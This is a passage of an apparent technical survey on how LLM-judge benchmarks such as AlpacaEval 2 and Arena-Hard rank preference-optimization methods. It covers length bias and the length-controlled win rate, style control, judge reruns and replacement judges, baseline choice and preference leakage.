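In the Mistral-Base setup of the SimPO table, the SFT model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 914 characters, and all nine tuned models averaged more, from 1,144 to 1,868. But in the Llama-3-Instruct setup, where the starting model already averaged 1,920 characters, six of the nine methods shortened the answers.

One cause of longer answers is the training data. If annotators or scoring models tend to choose the longer answer, a model can lower its loss partly by writing more. According to Meng and colleagues, the Mistral-Base data was strongly biased toward longer answers, while the chosen and rejected answers in Mistral-Instruct were of similar length. When they divided DPO's log-ratios by answer length, its length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% in Mistral-Base but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% in Mistral-Instruct.

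The loss can also add a length bias. CPO compares total log-probabilities, which fall with every extra token. Suppose each token has a log-probability of −1 and the two answers in a pair have 100 and 120 tokens, so their totals are −100 and −120. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the pair's weight in the next update is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ if the longer answer is the chosen one and $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$ if the shorter one is. Pairs that favour the longer answer therefore get about seven times as much weight.

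DPO starts with equal weights because it subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, but a longer answer still contributes more tokens to each update. SimPO removes both effects by dividing an answer's log-probability by its length. On held-out answers, the correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.34 after SimPO, 0.59 after DPO and 0.82 after SimPO without the division by length.

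### Why judges reward length

Longer answers are often better because they cover more of the question. To separate length from coverage, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the right verdict was a tie. Other pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, with headings, bold text and lists. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer.

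| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a length score can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be due to chance, but Llama and Gemini Pro clearly prefer longer ones. The preference for Markdown is stronger, and humans only partly share it. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The five did not include GPT-4 Turbo, the judge used for the SimPO table.

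It is hard to change a text's length without changing its content. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked three annotators whether small edits altered how much a scientific claim asserted. The annotators agreed that reformatting did not, but their pairwise agreement was only 69% on padding and 40% on elaboration. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", added a claim of its own. Even after a filter removed such phrases, one annotator thought that most of the explanatory asides changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. Some measured length bias may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as content.

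The size of the bias also depends on the test. In the same study, seven judges graded single claims instead of choosing between answers, and reformatting changed only 2.9% of their verdicts. Chen and colleagues also cite an audit of 21 judges that found almost no verbosity bias. Reward models vary too. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), one of five did better when the correct maths answer was the wordy one, and the other four did better when it was the concise one.

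A judge's length bias changes how methods rank only if their answers differ in length. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every speech judge preferred the longer of two equally rated answers, but the ranking of systems hardly changed, because the bias did not favour any particular system.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, derive the length-controlled win rate from a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts:

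$$P(\text{win on prompt } x) = \sigma\Big(\mu + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_x}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell)} + \psi\, g_x\Big)$$

The model term $\mu$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. In the length term, $\ell_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $\mathrm{sd}(\ell)$ is the standard deviation of these differences, and $\phi$ measures how much length helps. The function $\tanh$ levels off at −1 and 1, so a huge difference in length counts little more than a large one. In the prompt term, $g_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, estimated once from all the models on the leaderboard, and $\psi$ adapts it to the model. Each model's other coefficients come only from verdicts on its own answers, so adding a new model leaves old scores unchanged.

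Setting the length term to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and averaging the predictions over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate:

$$\mathrm{LC} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\mu + \psi\, g_x)\big]$$

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 30% into 70%.

In a hypothetical comparison of two methods, $\phi = 1$ for both and the prompt term is zero. Method A's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and method B's are half a standard deviation shorter.

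| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Length term | tanh(1) = +0.76 | tanh(−0.5) = −0.46 |
| Win probability with the length term | σ(−0.44) = 39% | σ(−1.36) = 20% |
| Win probability without it | σ(−1.2) = 23% | σ(−0.9) = 29% |

Method A wins easily on AlpacaEval 2's raw score but loses on its length-adjusted score. A benchmark that rewards length would put A ahead, so it would agree with the raw score but not the adjusted one.

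The regression estimates $\phi$ from differences between prompts, and $\phi$ is positive if the model wins more often where its answers are long relative to the baseline's. If a model always writes much more than the baseline, the length term is nearly constant, and the regression cannot separate it from the model term using the verdicts. The correction then relies on extrapolation and on a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The penalty also limits cheating. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only good ones of about the baseline's length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% without the penalty on $\phi$ and 12.2% with it.

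The correction removes only part of the sensitivity to length. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. For an older version of GPT-4, the range narrowed only from 13.8 points to 12.2. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of one tuned Llama-3-8B model varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested in the prompts. Many of the gaps between methods are smaller than that 6-point range.

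### Style control on Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard's style control is a similar regression that also covers formatting. LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, developed it for human votes and described it in *Does style matter?* (2024). It extends the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\mu_A - \mu_B + \sum_k c_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}$$

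The features $f_k$ are the counts of tokens, Markdown headings, bold passages and lists. The difference between two answers on each feature is divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens matter more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths $\mu$. All models share the style coefficients $c_k$, whereas AlpacaEval 2 fits a separate length coefficient for each model.

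In a regression on human votes, the coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for the three kinds of formatting were between 0.019 and 0.031. One unit of the normalized length difference raises an even chance of winning to 56%. Leaving length out of the regression raised the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111, so part of the apparent preference for lists is a preference for long answers.

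*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* applies the method to Arena-Hard, with density in place of counts for the Markdown features, and tests it by giving Llama-3.1-70B different instructions:

| Instruction to the model | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more Markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
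| Use no Markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Style control removes the nine points that the model gained by adding detail. The third row looks like an overcorrection, because extra Markdown hardly changed the ordinary score but the adjusted score fell by almost seven points. This can happen with shared coefficients, which subtract the average benefit of formatting from a model's score even if that model gained nothing from it.

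Meng and colleagues used version 0.1 of Arena-Hard before its maintainers added an option for style control. LMArena's documentation, *Arena-Hard-Auto*, shows leaderboards with and without the adjustment. Version 2.0 includes style control in its official configuration, according to Yorke. Style control can reverse the order of models with close scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct leads Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 21.3 to 20.6 without style control but trails by 18.3 to 19.8 with it. Two papers that both report "Arena-Hard" can therefore rank the same models differently.

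### The SimPO table counted again

The original swap counts for the SimPO table set an adjusted score against an unadjusted one, because they used AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate and Arena-Hard v0.1 without style control. Using the raw win rate instead leaves both benchmarks unadjusted:

| Setup | Swaps with length-controlled win rate | Swaps with raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 5 / 36 | 6 / 36 |
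| Llama-3-Instruct | 4 / 36 | 2 / 36 |
| Mistral-Base | 9 / 36 | 8 / 35 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 20 / 35 | 7 / 35 |
| All four | 38 / 143 (27%) | 23 / 142 (16%) |

Of the 38 original swaps, 20 remain, 17 disappear and one becomes a tie. Three new ones appear, for a net fall of 15. Mistral-Instruct accounts for 13 of that fall, and without that setup the swap rate falls only from 17% to 15%.

Besides the different Mistral-Base scores, the appendix to the same paper gives different scores for RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO in Llama-3-Base, apparently because somebody mixed up rows. If we use the appendix scores throughout, the totals become 35 and 20, a fall of the same size. Meng and colleagues also repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with a stronger reward model to choose the training pairs. In the repeat, the swaps fall from 9 of 35 to 6 of 35.

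### Why Mistral-Instruct stands out

Ordering the methods in this setup by the length of their AlpacaEval 2 answers shows what the correction does. AlpacaEval 2 measures length in characters, and Arena-Hard measures it in tokens.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 length | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Change | Arena-Hard length | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | 1,784 | 24.5 | 27.3 | +2.8 | 495 | 16.1 |
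| DPO | 1,808 | 24.9 | 26.8 | +1.9 | 518 | 16.3 |
| KTO | 1,901 | 23.6 | 24.5 | +0.9 | 496 | 17.9 |
| RRHF | 1,927 | 24.8 | 25.3 | +0.5 | 517 | 18.1 |
| ORPO | 2,022 | 24.9 | 24.5 | −0.4 | 527 | 20.8 |
| IPO | 2,024 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 0.0 | 740 | 16.2 |
| SLiC-HF | 2,088 | 24.6 | 24.1 | −0.5 | 578 | 18.9 |
| SimPO | 2,193 | 34.8 | 32.1 | −2.7 | 539 | 21.0 |
| CPO | 3,245 | 28.8 | 23.8 | −5.0 | 812 | 22.6 |

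The baseline's answers average about 2,050 characters. The length correction raises the win rates of the four methods whose answers are clearly shorter than this and lowers those of the three whose answers are longer. ORPO's and IPO's answers average within 30 characters of the baseline's, and their win rates change by at most 0.4 points. Meng and colleagues say SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one, and cite this as evidence that it does not exploit length, but here its raw win rate is higher.

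R-DPO, DPO, KTO, RRHF, ORPO and SLiC-HF have raw win rates within 1.3 points of each other, so the length correction largely decides their order. Arena-Hard almost completely reverses the length-controlled order of these six methods and CPO, because among them the length-controlled win rate tends to fall as answers get longer, while the Arena-Hard score tends to rise. The method with shorter answers has the higher length-controlled win rate in 19 of 20 untied pairs, and the method with longer answers has the higher Arena-Hard score in 18 of 21 pairs.

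CPO is the extreme case. Its answers are about 50% longer than SimPO's in this setup, though not in the others, and the length correction moves it from second place to eighth. With the raw win rate, its swaps here fall from seven to one, the pair with SimPO. CPO leads the other six methods by at least 3.9 points on the raw win rate, so the agreement with Arena-Hard on those six pairs is unlikely to be luck.

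A rough calculation suggests that style could account for most of CPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5% to 53.5%, an increase of 0.36 in log-odds. The same increase in log-odds would take DPO from 16.3% to 21.8%, close to CPO's 22.6%. This assumes that the difference in style between DPO and CPO is comparable to the change caused by asking Llama for more detail. Longer answers also do not always score higher. IPO's answers are 43% longer than DPO's, yet the two methods score almost the same.

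The other seven pairs that stop being swaps in Mistral-Instruct are weaker evidence because their raw win rates differ by at most one point. The length correction probably created these swaps by separating methods that the judge had rated about equally. But with a different sample of prompts, some of these pairs could have had the opposite raw order and would still count as swaps.

Length can therefore plausibly explain 13 of the 20 swaps in Mistral-Instruct. The six that involve CPO are the firmest cases. In the other setups, length can explain at most five of 18 swaps: three in Llama-3-Instruct, two in Mistral-Base and none in Llama-3-Base. Overall, it can explain at most 18 of the 38 swaps (47%), or 15 (39%) after subtracting the three new swaps. The recount does not cover the case where both benchmarks adjust for length, because Meng and colleagues did not publish style-controlled Arena-Hard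 scores.

### When length carries information

Two benchmarks that both reward padding will agree about a method that pads, so fewer swaps do not make the raw win rate the better measure. But extra length can also be useful, and correcting for it then removes quality along with bias. LMSYS acknowledge this problem with their own regression, which relies on observed answers rather than experiments that vary length. Their example is step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. The regression would attribute some of the gain in accuracy to length and subtract it.

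Soumik's results support the objection. When he cut answers short, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, including the two that did not favor answers that were merely expanded. Part of the association between length and winning is therefore a justified preference for complete answers. Corrections for length can also go too far. To control for length, RewardBench kept correct answers no longer than incorrect ones, but Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter answer was then correct for 59.7% of pairs.

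By contrast, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical questions, found that the preferred answers were systematically longer even where they were no better on safety-critical points. Dubois and colleagues also have evidence that their correction does not simply reward short answers. When they told six models to be concise, every model's length-controlled win rate fell. Either the correction was too weak to offset the judge's bias toward longer answers, or the shorter answers had lost something of value.

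The main argument for AlpacaEval 2's length correction is that it raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters also like long answers, so the improvement suggests that the AlpacaEval judge's bias was stronger than theirs. But the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, and the 38 models ranged from weak early chatbots to GPT-4 Turbo. The result is limited evidence that the correction is accurate to within two or three points for nine versions of the same Mistral model.

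CPO's average answer is 1,400 characters longer than DPO's, and neither win rate shows whether the extra text helps the reader. The raw win rate gives credit for the extra text whatever it contains, while the adjusted one removes credit for length even where the text is useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes stating the desired length in the prompt, because the right length is unclear for many questions. Testing the CPO and DPO checkpoints this way would show which method produces better answers at the same length.

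## Judging the same answers again: judge reruns, instructions and replacement judges

A length correction starts from the judge's verdicts, which depend on chance in a particular run, the judge's instructions, and which model does the judging. Researchers can measure these effects by having the same answers judged again. Because the answers stay fixed, training seeds and answer sampling cannot cause a change in the verdicts.

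### The same judge, run again

Yorke did all the reruns of the GPT-4.1 judge on the same day, with a fixed version of the model. The reruns changed 21.2% of the outcomes but moved the score by only about one point, because most of the changes cancelled out. GPT-4.1 mini's answers scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 in the three runs. Of the 105 prompts whose outcomes changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards the baseline.

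Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other. Among prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties, 43.4% changed, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner.

A shift of one point can still change a model's rank when scores are close. Yorke compared GPT-4.1 mini with 27 other models that had published judgments, and it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 in the three runs because several neighbouring models scored within about two points of it. Many of the methods in the SimPO table are just as close.

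The 21.2% figure is probably too high for those methods, though. Yorke chose two models whose published comparison was near 50%, which makes close calls common, while the methods in the SimPO table lose most of their comparisons. Yorke also cites a study that reran four judges ten times at temperature zero and found that 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts changed.

### New instructions for the same judge

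In the same study, GPT-4.1 judged the answers under eight sets of instructions, one for each combination of three choices. The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own or a version that put accuracy first. The judge either reasoned before giving its verdict or gave only the verdict. The instructions either described the task as coding assistance or did not describe it.

A direct comparison of two setups would exaggerate the effect of the instructions, since a fifth of the outcomes can change when nothing else does. Yorke therefore subtracts the average test-retest disagreement of the two setups:

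$$\text{excess} = D_{AB} - \tfrac12\,(D_{AA} + D_{BB})$$

$D_{AB}$ is the share of prompts on which a run of setup A and a run of setup B have different outcomes, and $D_{AA}$ is the same share for two runs of A. For the accuracy-first criteria, the excess is 26.9 − ½(21.2 + 19.3), or 6.7 percentage points.

For a single prompt, let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities of outcome $k$ (win, tie or loss) under A and B. If the runs are independent, $D_{AA} = 1-\sum p_k^2$ and $D_{AB} = 1-\sum p_k q_k$, so the expected excess is $\tfrac12\sum(p_k-q_k)^2$. This is zero only if the outcome probabilities are the same under both setups. The expected excess is therefore positive even when one setup is merely more consistent than the other. If A returns a win 60% of the time and a tie otherwise, while B always returns a win, the expected excess is 16 percentage points, even though a win is the most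 likely outcome under both.

| Setup | Change in score | Outcomes that differ from the default (%) | Changes when the setup itself is rerun (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | | | 21.2 | |
| Coding description added | +0.5 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 6.7 |
| Verdict only | −4.1 | 41.6 | 5.6 | 28.2 |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | −4.0 | 46.6 | 2.0 | 35.0 |

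Putting accuracy first hardly changed the score, but it changed more outcomes than chance can explain. The coding description had a small effect, mostly on the maths prompts, which it described incorrectly. Asking for the verdict alone had by far the largest effect of the three choices. It mainly increased ties, from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes, while only 4.0% of prompts switched winner. That setup also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

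The verdict-only setups were also the most repeatable, with 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changing on a rerun. AlpacaEval 2's judge likewise returns a single token, so its verdicts probably vary less between runs than Arena-Hard's.

A judge's verdicts can be repeatable without being good. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but strongly preferred one position. Answers in that position won about 69% of the time with Qwen and 63% with Gemini. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Arena-Hard judges each pair in both orders, so all of that judge's verdicts would become ties.

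Yorke's experiment involves one pair of models, so it cannot show whether new instructions would reorder several methods. If the verdict-only setup lowered every score by four points, the methods' order would stay the same. It would change only if the instructions affected some methods more than others, for instance if accuracy-first criteria penalised a method that makes more confident mistakes.

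### A different judge

Yorke also gave the default instructions to two other models, in single runs from May 2026. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by 0.2 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead changed 35.0% of them and lowered the score by 4.0 points. In both cases, about 8% of prompts switched from one winner to the other, four times the rate for a rerun of GPT-4.1.

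Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether a new judge also reorders systems, using nine commercial and open models. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, with each pair shown in both orders. A user of the site had already voted on each pair. They estimated Bradley-Terry strengths and ranked the nine systems once from the users' votes and once from each judge's verdicts.

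The second column of the table below shows Cohen's kappa, which measures how much a judge's verdicts agree with the votes beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column is calculated from Kendall's tau and the 36 pairs that nine systems form.

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Pairs in the opposite order |
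|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The table also implies a minimum level of disagreement between judges. If Haiku reverses the human order of 2 of the 36 pairs and Luna reverses 15, the two judges must order at least 13 pairs differently, a swap rate of at least 36%, even though they saw the same prompts, answers and instructions. Changing the judge can therefore reorder systems as much as changing the benchmark does in the SimPO table, where the pooled swap rate is 27%.

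Luna may not be a typical judge. It ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim cannot tell whether the model or this setting caused its poor agreement. But the larger Claude models also agreed less with the votes than the small one did. They may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than the site's users do, so their lower agreement does not mean they are worse judges.

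More verdicts from the same judge would not have solved the problem. In the human votes, 23 pairs of systems had a gap of at least ten points. On 22 of them, samples of 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite nearly always favored the same system as the votes. Luna failed to match the votes reliably on 16 of the 23 at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. A researcher also cannot assume that a judge validated on one kind of prompt will do well on another. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench comparisons but 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness.

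The human ranking is uncertain. For 10 of the 33 pairs of systems compared directly, the votes showed no significant preference, so some of the reversals probably reflect noise in the votes. With only nine systems, reversing one pair changes tau by 0.06. Han and Kim simulated judges that agreed with the votes as often as the real judges did but made their errors at random, and every observed tau fell within the range these simulations produced. The rankings alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a judge's consistent preferences from random error. The systems were also finished models from several companies, not checkpoints trained from one SFT model.

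### Why agreement between judges proves little

A researcher without human votes might repeat a comparison with a second judge and trust the result if both agree. This works well if the judges make independent errors. Suppose each judge picks the better answer in 80% of pairs. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. But if they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair and are right only 80% of the time.

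Han and Kim found examples of both situations among the 23 pairs on which the human votes showed a significant preference (a slightly different criterion from the ten-point gap). Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the votes on 22 pairs and made the same mistake on the other, so requiring them to agree removed no errors. Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only 7. Requiring Haiku to agree screened out most of Luna's mistakes, leaving 8 conclusions of which 7 were right, but it also left the other 15 pairs without a conclusion. Without the human votes, a researcher would see two judges agreeing in either case and could not tell which situation applied.

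The judges often make errors on the same comparisons. Where Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all picked a winner, all three contradicted the user 15.8% of the time, against 3.5% if their disagreements with the user had been independent. The judges may share a bias, or the overlap may arise because each comparison has only one vote, so when a user makes an unusual choice, every sensible judge is marked wrong. Han and Kim cannot separate the two explanations, but they point out that the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about a pair of systems, where users' individual quirks average out over many votes. Their results suggest that a small set of human votes, used to find out which judge suits the task, would be more useful than a second judge.

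### The SimPO checkpoints with a new judge

Researchers sometimes have to replace a judge. OpenAI has retired GPT-4 Turbo (1106), the original judge for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1, so nobody can score a new method exactly as the methods in the SimPO table were scored. Qu and colleagues ran into this problem and tested GPT-4.1 as a replacement judge on Arena-Hard. They scored the Llama-3-Base checkpoints released with SimPO, covering the SFT model and eight of the nine methods. The table compares their results with the original scores and gives each method's rank among the eight in brackets.

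| Model | v0.1, GPT-4 Turbo (%) | v0.1, GPT-4.1 (%) | v2.0 hard prompts, GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 23.4 (1) | 20.1 (2) | 1.8 (3) |
| IPO | 17.8 (2) | 13.4 (5) | 1.4 (4=) |
| R-DPO | 17.2 (3) | 14.5 (4) | 1.4 (4=) |
| DPO | 15.9 (4) | 16.3 (3) | 2.3 (2) |
| KTO | 12.5 (5) | 10.3 (7) | 0.7 (7) |
| ORPO | 10.8 (6) | 12.4 (6) | 1.1 (6) |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0 (7) | 7.7 (8) | 0.5 (8) |
| CPO | 5.8 (8) | 22.4 (1) | 7.4 (1) |
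| SFT model | 3.3 (below all) | 26.4 (above all) | 9.2 (above all) |

CPO rises from last to first among the tuned models, and the SFT model moves from below all of them to above them. On the same 500 prompts, the old and new scores put 11 of the 28 pairs of methods in opposite orders, a swap rate of 39%. Seven of the 11 pairs involve CPO. The SimPO paper's appendix lists conflicting old scores for CPO (11.6%) and SLiC-HF (10.3%). With those scores, CPO rises from sixth to first and the number of swaps falls to nine.

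By comparison, only 4 of the same 28 pairs changed order between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard when GPT-4 Turbo judged both. When GPT-4.1 judged both versions of Arena-Hard, which have different prompts and baselines, only one of 27 untied pairs (SimPO and DPO) changed order. The order of the methods therefore depended more on who ran the evaluation and which judge they used than on the prompts.

The new scores also put DPO, R-DPO and IPO in the same order as AlpacaEval 2 does, so three of the setup's five swaps disappear. Those three swaps are therefore poor evidence that IPO is particularly strong on technical prompts.

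The judge does not explain all of this. The SFT model's score rose to eight times its old value, while the scores of seven of the eight methods moved by at most 4.4 points. General leniency in GPT-4.1 would have raised those seven scores too. A bias toward long or short answers does not fit either, because in the original evaluation the SFT model's Arena-Hard answers were the shortest, at 437 tokens on average, and CPO's were the longest, at 800.

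The jump from 3.3% to 26.4% may be partly due to changes other than the judge. Qu and colleagues started from the released checkpoints, so they probably generated new answers. Different decoding settings, another chat template (the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's) or the wrong checkpoint could each change a score. The 26.4% looks high, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, scored only 22.3% with the original judge. The SFT model is also weak on AlpacaEval 2, where it scored 6.2%. But the error could equally be in the original run, for example if a template problem spoiled the SFT model's answers. Having GPT-4.1 judge the original answers would show how much the judge contributed.

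Qu and colleagues concluded that scores from different judging setups may not be comparable, and left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation. Their method, LSC-DPO, has no Arena-Hard score. They kept AlpacaEval 2 and report following its official settings, although those settings specify the retired GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

### GPT-4o as the replacement

With GPT-4o as judge, the methods also ranked differently than in the SimPO table, though again the judge was not the only change. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o on Arena-Hard v0.1 in *Triple Preference Optimization*, partly because it was cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo. They first had both models judge answers from their own method, TPO, which learns from three ranked answers to each prompt. Three volunteer researchers then checked 100 of the judgments and agreed more often with GPT-4o. All the answers came from one method,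 so this check could not show which judge would be better at ranking several methods.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the released Llama-3-Instruct checkpoints scored as follows: DPO 40.9%, IPO 40.1%, CPO 35.6%, SimPO 35.1%, ORPO 34.8%, KTO 34.7% and SLiC-HF 28.6%. SimPO, which led the original table for this starting model, came fourth of seven. But these checkpoints appear to be later versions, trained on pairs selected with a stronger reward model, so the new training data may have caused the change.

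The DPO checkpoint for Mistral-Instruct allows a cleaner comparison, because its training data apparently stayed the same. It scored 16.3% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 19.9% with GPT-4o. If a paper compared the second score with the other methods' original scores, DPO would rank fourth of nine instead of seventh, even though the model hadn't changed. Old checkpoints therefore need to be scored again whenever the judge changes.

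Saeidi and colleagues also measured the effect of a chat template. When they gave an Instruct model trained with TPO the template designed for the base version of Mistral, its Arena-Hard score fell by 1.3 points and its GSM8K accuracy rose by 2.6. Both changes are far smaller than the SFT model's 23-point jump, although a template a model has never seen could do more damage.

### When the baseline decides the order

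A benchmark that compares methods only with a shared baseline ranks A above B if A has the higher win rate against that baseline. This assumes that A would also beat B directly. The assumption always holds under the Bradley-Terry model, where A's win rate against a baseline $c$ is $\sigma(r_A - r_c)$ and $r$ measures strength. A's win rate is higher than B's whenever $r_A > r_B$, so every baseline gives the same order.

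Real judges do not fit the model perfectly because their verdicts can be non-transitive: a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for this on AlpacaEval's instructions, using four sets of three models and averaging over both answer orders. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of the instructions. The rate was highest when all three models were similarly strong, as checkpoints trained from one SFT model often are. The verdicts of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of the instructions in all four sets.

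These inconsistencies mostly disappear when results are averaged. When Xu and colleagues compared the overall results of 20 models, they found no case in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. But the sizes of the wins did not fit a single scale of strength, and the models ranked in a different order when the baseline was Llama-3-70B instead of Claude 3 Opus.

Xu and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to non-transitive verdicts, but a transitive judge can also produce it. Suppose half of the prompts are everyday and half are technical, each answer has a fixed quality, and the better answer always wins. The weak baseline's answers all have quality 2, and the strong baseline's all have quality 4.

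| | Quality, everyday | Quality, technical | Win rate against the weak baseline | Win rate against the strong baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 5 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Method B | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0% |

B wins easily with the weak baseline but loses just as clearly with the strong one. A method that is sometimes excellent does better against a strong baseline than one that is always adequate, and the order reverses against a weak baseline. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 use different baselines (GPT-4 Turbo and an older GPT-4), so this could explain some of the swaps in the SimPO table, though the published averages are not enough to tell how many.

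A very strong baseline also leaves too few wins to compare. Against o3-mini, seven of the eight tuned Llama checkpoints in Qu and colleagues' evaluation scored 2.3% or less. The gap between DPO and SimPO on version 2.0 is half a percentage point, or two and a half wins on 500 prompts.

Researchers can avoid choosing a baseline by comparing every model with every other and estimating Bradley-Terry strengths from all the results. When Xu and colleagues did this for their 20 models, Kendall's tau with the Chatbot Arena ranking rose from 0.82 to 0.86. Nine methods would require 36 comparisons per prompt instead of nine. Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that reduces the comparisons needed to add a model to a long leaderboard. It pairs the new model with opponents of similar strength and takes about $\log_2 M$ comparisons for $M$ existing models.

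### Judges that share a taste with the training data

Some judges favour models from their own company. Han and Kim measured how much more highly each judge scored a company's systems than the human voters did, then compared the judge's own company with the others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured its own company by 19 points, Claude Opus 5.5 by 17 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 13. Both Claude judges ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine systems, while the human voters ranked it seventh.

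Company ties do not explain every preference. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored Anthropic's systems 14 points lower than the voters did. GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's systems but scored Anthropic's 25 points higher than the voters did. The judges could favour models whose writing style resembles their own, or the voters could have unusual taste. Comparing the judges' scores with the votes cannot show whether the judges or the voters are right.

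Tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B can pick up the judge's preferences from their training labels, even though they are not the judge's own models. As Saeidi and colleagues describe, GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, the data set used for the Base setups in the SimPO table. GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, then judged the benchmarks. If GPT-4 gives high scores to a kind of answer that readers do not care for, preference tuning trains the model to write such answers, and the related judge scores them highly. Researchers call this preference leakage.

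Leakage would mainly exaggerate the tuned models' advantage over the SFT model, since every method in a Base setup learned from the same labels. It could change the order of the methods if some learned GPT-4's preferences better than others. But GPT-4 Turbo judged both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so leakage would make the benchmarks disagree only if it also helped a method more on one than on the other. GPT-4's labels are an unlikely cause of the 20 swaps in Mistral-Instruct, where the small scoring model PairRM chose the training pairs.

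Han and Kim's figures cannot show how large the effect is, because they compare systems by company, not by the source of their training labels. A direct test would be to train each method twice on the same answers, using labels from a different judge each time, and have both judges score all the resulting models. If there were leakage, models would have an extra advantage when scored by the judge that labelled their training data.

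## Scoring the same models with reward models

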